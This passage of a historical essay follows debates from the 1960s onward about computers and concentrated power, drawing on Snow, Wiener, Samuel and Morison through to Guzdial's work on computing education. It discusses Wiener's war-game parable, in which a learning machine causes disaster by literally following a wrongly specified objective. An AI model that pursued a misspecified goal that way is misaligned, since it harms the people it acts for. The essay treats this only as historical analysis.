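Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and he was right on the narrow point that a machine adds nothing to what is put into it. In the checkers example, the new weight of 4 follows from the programmer's rules and the record of past games. But "put in" can mean that the program and its data determine the result, or that somebody knew the result and wanted it. Anyone who writes down the rules of multiplication has put in the product of every pair of numbers in the first sense, without knowing most of the answers. Wiener's argument needed only the fact that people often don't know what the machines they make will produce. Samuel's program was good evidence for this, since it came to play far better than Samuel did.

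The rebuttal also fails to address the war game. The machine there has no will and causes the disaster by following its instructions exactly. Wiener brought in genies and talismans because they take people literally, so saying that a machine does only what its programmer has told it to do hardly answers him.

Samuel has a better case against Wiener's wilder language. Wiener wrote that the domination of mankind by machines, which the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen, was coming "nearer and nearer", which does suggest a machine with ambitions. In 1952 Wiener had said more calmly that the dangers of the machine were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted that phrase in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as an example of Wiener's complacency at the time, which he attributed partly to a mistaken belief that computers would always be severely limited.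 Samuel thought that Wiener had later become almost paranoid about automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified, because computers had done so much good. That is weak evidence about the war game, because computers could do much good in offices and laboratories without anyone having tested what happens when a learning machine controls missiles.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that machines should take on some problems that still seemed to need human intelligence. If he was right that a machine's intentions are always its programmer's, then Snow's question about the handful of people applies directly to programmers. Samuel's argument implies that they are responsible for the machine, but it leaves open who chooses them or checks their work.

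### Morison and the question of ends

Elting Morison, the other discussant, taught industrial history at MIT. He came to Snow's subject through military history. He had written a biography of the American admiral William Sims, and in 1960 he published one of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war when the United States built and used the atomic bomb.

Morison's 1950 lecture "Gunfire at Sea" is useful to compare with Snow's parable. Around 1900 Sims, then a junior officer, learned from the British how a gunner could keep a gun on its target while the ship rolled. He sent report after report to Washington. The officials responsible for guns tried the method on dry land, where there was no roll, and declared it impossible. Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home and put him in charge of target practice. The navy's shooting improved enormously.

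In Snow's terms, court politics corrected a failure of hierarchical politics. Sims, a lone expert with a powerful patron, was right, and the officials who checked his claim were wrong. But the navy could test gunnery by firing at a target and counting the holes, which strategic bombing and nuclear war don't allow, so Roosevelt did not have to rely on Sims's judgment for long. Churchill had no comparably quick test of Lindemann's figures, which may be a better reason to fear the lone adviser than the adviser's character.

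Morison's later views were close to Wiener's. In a 1964 lecture at Harvard he said that universities had been too busy with technical knowledge and had not worried enough about "the ends to which we will put this knowledge", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Social Sciences Hold Key to Control Of Technology, M.I.T. Professor Says*. He looked to the social sciences for help. In 1948 Dubarle had similarly advised the teams building cybernetics to add some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher, and Wiener had endorsed the suggestion.

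### Where Wiener and Snow parted

Wiener, like Snow, wrote that a few people were gaining power over life and death, and that scientists could not escape responsibility by claiming only to make the tools. In the 1960 article he remarked that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master, because no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He meant this as a warning about machines, but it also describes court politics. Lindemann depended on Churchill for his position and still shaped Churchill's decisions.

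Snow and Wiener differed over how much the experts understand. In Snow's account, politicians cannot follow the scientific argument, but scientists can, or at least good ones like Tizard. Wiener added a case in which scientists cannot follow the machine in time. Snow's remedy is somewhat weaker in that case. Tizard and Blackett could rework Lindemann's estimate because it was ordinary arithmetic on figures they could examine. A second committee checking a learning machine's policy would have to reconstruct reasons that the machine's designers might not know.

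Snow also believed that scientists had the foresight governments lacked, but Wiener was much more doubtful. Science develops so slowly, he wrote, that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life, and any one scientist can see only a very limited part. Scientists had to use all their imagination to examine where new powers might lead, and even then they would only partly succeed. Snow's own forecast that nuclear explosions were certain within ten years proved wrong, which supports Wiener's view.

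Snow was stronger than Wiener on institutions. Wiener told people to examine a machine's purpose before starting it, but did not say who should examine it or what would happen if they disagreed. In the war game, someone must still decide how many points a city is worth. If a few officials settle that figure in a classified meeting, Wiener's precaution depends on the kind of closed politics Snow had described at Harvard.

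## Later statements and later readers, 1962 to 2026

The war game in Wiener's 1960 article goes wrong because somebody writes the wrong rule. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion with a preface dated August 1963, Wiener asked why anyone would want a machine to make such a decision. He described a kind of engineer and organiser, the "gadget worshiper", who finds human beings unreliable and picks meek subordinates who do as they are told. Such a person likes machines even better because they are fast and never object.

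Snow had said at Harvard that the person at the top of a hierarchy needs the consent of people lower down. Replacing subordinates with machines leaves fewer people who might withhold that consent, so automation could concentrate power even if everyone involved understood the program perfectly.

Wiener suspected a second motive, though he admitted it was hard to establish in any particular case. People who face a terrible decision want to shift the responsibility to chance, their superiors, or a device they don't fully understand but presume to be objective. Shipwrecked men draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Some members of a firing squad get blank cartridges, so that none of them can be sure of having killed. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in much the same way.

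These are analogies, and Wiener named no official who had used a computer to avoid responsibility. Still, they add a possibility that Snow had not considered. Snow's handful of men at least know that they are deciding, but if a machine stands between them and the result, each may sincerely believe that somebody else decided, or that nobody did.

Wiener also explained why the rules of a nuclear war game were likely to underestimate the damage. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so people had to guess how much damage it would do, and those who guessed low could present themselves as patriots. If such a war made no military sense, generals would lose much of their purpose and missile companies their market. In 1942, too, supporting an estimate that favoured the bombing campaign had looked loyal, and people had called Tizard a defeatist for doubting it. The same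 pressure would affect numbers such as the penalty a war game assigns to a lost city.

### What Wiener wanted machines to do

Wiener did not want people to give up computers. The United States and Russia both wanted machine translation for reading each other's documents, and he thought the best hope for it was a learning machine with an expert translator as its critic. The translator would correct the machine's exercises as a schoolteacher does, and could then handle far more text than before. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree.

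Both arrangements depend on quick feedback, which the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had lacked. Wiener doubted that "failsafe" devices would compensate for missing feedback, because an engineer can make a pump fail harmlessly only after recognising how it might fail.

Wiener returned to the subject in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, which U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. He said the danger was intellectual laziness, and that people who let the machine decide how they should use it, whether from laziness or cowardice, were in for trouble. He estimated that people used computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases, and said many buyers wanted the machine to supply intelligence they didn't have. He gave no basis for the figure, which is best taken as an expression of exasperation.

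Wiener's advice on nuclear weapons was more specific. He wanted a system that would predict what would happen if someone pushed the button under many different circumstances, and indicate when not to push it. Some people wanted a system that would indicate when to push it. Under Wiener's proposal, a person would still make the decision. But Lindemann had only advised Churchill, too, and a president who cannot check a computer's forecast is in roughly Churchill's position. Wiener's proposal would work much better if people outside the group making the decision could rerun the forecast with different assumptions.

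The same issue of the magazine quoted Robert Fano, the director of Project MAC, an MIT project to build a computer system that more than a hundred people could use at once. Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but nobody would think of banning. The comparison leaves out ownership, since hardly anybody in 1964 could buy a computer, while almost anybody could buy a knife.

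### Computing from a socket in the wall

Martin Greenberger, who had edited the 1962 volume, thought people might not need to buy their own computers. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article for The Atlantic, Greenberger (1964) proposed an "information utility" that would supply computing to homes, offices and classrooms much as a power company supplies electricity. Three cents already bought about 30,000 additions or similar operations on a large machine. Sharing the machine among many small users could multiply the real cost several times, because so much of its work went into switching between them, but he expected new designs to solve this problem. He thought such a service might be as common as the telephone by 2000.

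This is the most hopeful answer from the period to the worry that a few people would control computers. Subscribers could use one another's programs. They could also dial up a simulation centre and ask what would happen if some condition changed, which is close to what Wiener's forecast needed. Someone in Tizard's position could have reworked the figures at home on a terminal, provided the government had released them. However, Greenberger expected that most users would lack the knowledge and desire to build their own models, and that the centre would help to build and test them. Those users would still depend on experts, although they could reach them by telephone.

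Having access to the service would not give people control over it either. Greenberger predicted that if private companies ran the industry, one or two giant firms would probably dominate it. He leaned towards a regulated monopoly because the programs would be so expensive to write, but worried that regulation would weaken the competition that produces new ideas. The utility would also record much of daily life as a by-product. It could sell studies based on these records to companies and the government, and he foresaw that the data would eventually feed directly into the mechanisms that regulate the economy. He conceded that computer-run markets joined to computer-regulated credit might sound "more than a bit Orwellian", but he thought the possible benefits were enormous.

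Greenberger's example of personalised insurance shows how such a system could move money between people without any public decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an insurer's customers cost it $50 a year each, half cost it $150, and everyone pays $100. A rival with better data offers the lower-cost half a premium of $60. They leave, and the first insurer must now charge the rest at least $150 to avoid a loss. Greenberger pointed out that the less risky half would get better rates and that the firm using the computer would gain, but he did not discuss the riskier half. Whoever chooses which facts count as risk decides who pays more, and customers at a terminal cannot see that choice because they are shown only the price.

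### Snow in office

Snow returned to the subject on 27 January 1965 in a talk at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, published in April 1966. He was by then parliamentary secretary at Britain's new Ministry of Technology. He called the computer by far the most remarkable machine yet made. He predicted that computers would record all our payments, in and out, and make many details of our personal lives available to central government, which he said would make governing very much easier.

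Snow agreed that this had disadvantages, but the chief one he could see was psychological: people might feel that the technological tide was submerging them. His answer is surprising, because he had warned MIT about a handful of people deciding in secret. A government that can look up any citizen's payments while keeping its own reasons secret has more of the kind of power he had complained about. He did not ask who would be allowed to see the records. He joked about a computer error that led a bank to credit an English housewife with £2,300,000.

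His forecast about work has the same gap. He thought that in the very long run ten or twenty per cent of the population would have to work extremely hard, at harder managerial tasks than anyone had faced before, while perhaps 80 per cent would be permanently underemployed. He thought this need not happen for a hundred years or so, because the rich countries had the poor ones to help. Snow would accept this outcome, because most people in history had worked from the cradle to the grave for very little, but he feared that the 80 per cent would lose their sense of purpose. He did not discuss their losing influence over decisions. If a fifth of the population ran everything and the rest had no work to withhold, the majority would lose one of its main ways of making the minority listen.

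Wiener had similarly told U.S. News & World Report that society could no longer value people by the work they did. Snow was less worried than Wiener about the machines themselves. He had heard ingenious physicists say that by 2000 a computer could surpass any human brain in every respect, including imagination. He did not believe them, and he was right about the date. He also admitted that nobody yet understood the nature of these machines, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that foresight could soften most of their practical effects.

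### From secret decisions to programming for everyone

The 1961 lecture's most persistent recent reader is Mark Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies how people learn computing. He came to the proceedings through Perlis, another speaker. Guzdial (2008), *Paving the Way for Computational Thinking*, cites Perlis's argument that everyone should learn to program as part of a liberal education, but does not mention Snow. Guzdial (2023), *Broadening Participation in Computing by Moving Away from Computer Science*, is a set of lecture slides, one of which is devoted to Snow's sentence about the handful of people. The slides list Snow with Perlis and others as people who were "all arguing for computing education" long before Silicon Valley.

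That goes too far if it rests on the quoted sentence, which is about secrecy and isolation and doesn't recommend any course of study. Getting from Snow's warning to Guzdial's remedy takes extra steps. The first is that important decisions increasingly pass through computers, so the few people who understand computers gain influence over those decisions. The second is that if many more people understood computers, they could follow the decisions and argue about them, and elected governments could then bring the decisions under control.

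The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave most of this reasoning in radio lectures in 1966, and Guzdial puts him directly after Snow. Naur wanted computing in general education so that its use would be an ordinary democratic question rather than "a matter for a small group of experts". He called this understanding a necessary condition for human supremacy over computers, though it may not be a sufficient one.

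In the abstract of a conference keynote, Guzdial (2023) wrote that computing education had not become the democratizing force its pioneers imagined, and that only "a privileged class" understood and created a critical part of the world. According to his slides from that year, over 90 per cent of American high school students never take a computer science class. His answer is to teach computing in the classes students already take. Far more Black and Hispanic students take the national advanced examination in American history than the one in computer science principles, so he and his colleagues build small programming languages, learnable in ten minutes, for use in history and other classes.

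In *Teaspoons of Computing for All Students in All Classes*, Guzdial (2024) describes a computing programme for arts and science students that he helped to start at Michigan. It had 25 students in autumn 2022 and 428 two years later. When he asked scholars of social justice what students should know about the internet, the historian LaKisha Simmons said they should first know that databases exist. None of the state or national school standards he checked contained the word "database". Students in one course now query databases, analyse what the Web records about them, and build biased chatbots to see how misinformation spreads. Another course explains how ChatGPT works. This material is much closer to Snow's 1965 prediction about personal records than a traditional first programming course would be.

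Research that Guzdial described in 2008 suggests that the design of a programming language also affects how many people can check a rule written in it. In ordinary programs, "if this, do that" is often followed by "else" and an alternative, and the reader has to work out when the alternative applies. Thomas Green and his colleagues tested a version that repeated the condition in full, and novices corrected mistakes in it ten times faster. A government could publish its rules in a form that more citizens could read, so the public's ignorance is partly a result of how the experts write.

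### What understanding leaves out

Readers of Snow disagree about who needs more education. *Two cultures* (2020) recounts that the Estonian president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, drew on *The Two Cultures* at the Munich Security Conference in 2014. He complained that "computer geeks" who knew nothing of the basic writings of liberal democracy were devising ever better ways to track people, simply because they could. His complaint suggests that technical experts need to learn about politics. Gabriel Egan, also starting from *The Two Cultures*, argued instead that people in the humanities should learn quantitative methods as undergraduates, because they often can't tell a feasible computational investigation from an impossible one. The journalist Bill Thompson, in *The 10 Cultures Problem*, asked whether citizens need to write code or only to grasp a few of its principles.

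Thompson's lower standard may often be enough for checking a published rule, but no amount of training will give people access to a secret one. A student who has taken Guzdial's course knows that a website can keep a log of every visit, but cannot read the log unless the owner agrees or the law compels it. The course also covers the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union law that gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them. Education helps people use that right by teaching them that the data exists and how to make sense of it.

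Ownership is harder to change through education. A million people could understand how ChatGPT works and still have no vote in the company that runs it. They might elect a government that regulates the company, and their understanding would probably improve the regulation, but this would also take political organisation. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) makes the related argument that data scientists could not solve social problems merely by recognising their own influence, and that democracy is in danger when unelected technical experts make core decisions about government out of public view.

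*The history of digital ethics* (2025) credits Wiener with warning about AI before the term existed. It quotes his recollection in *Cybernetics* that, long before Nagasaki, he had seen in the new machines a "social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". It also mentions the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who asked in 1968 how people in a computerised world could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers". Weizsäcker proposed a Hippocratic oath for scientists. An oath could bind scientists even in secret laboratories and private firms, where the public cannot see their work. But an employer can hire people who haven't sworn it, and Wiener had seen the same difficulty in 1948 with any boycott by scrupulous scientists.
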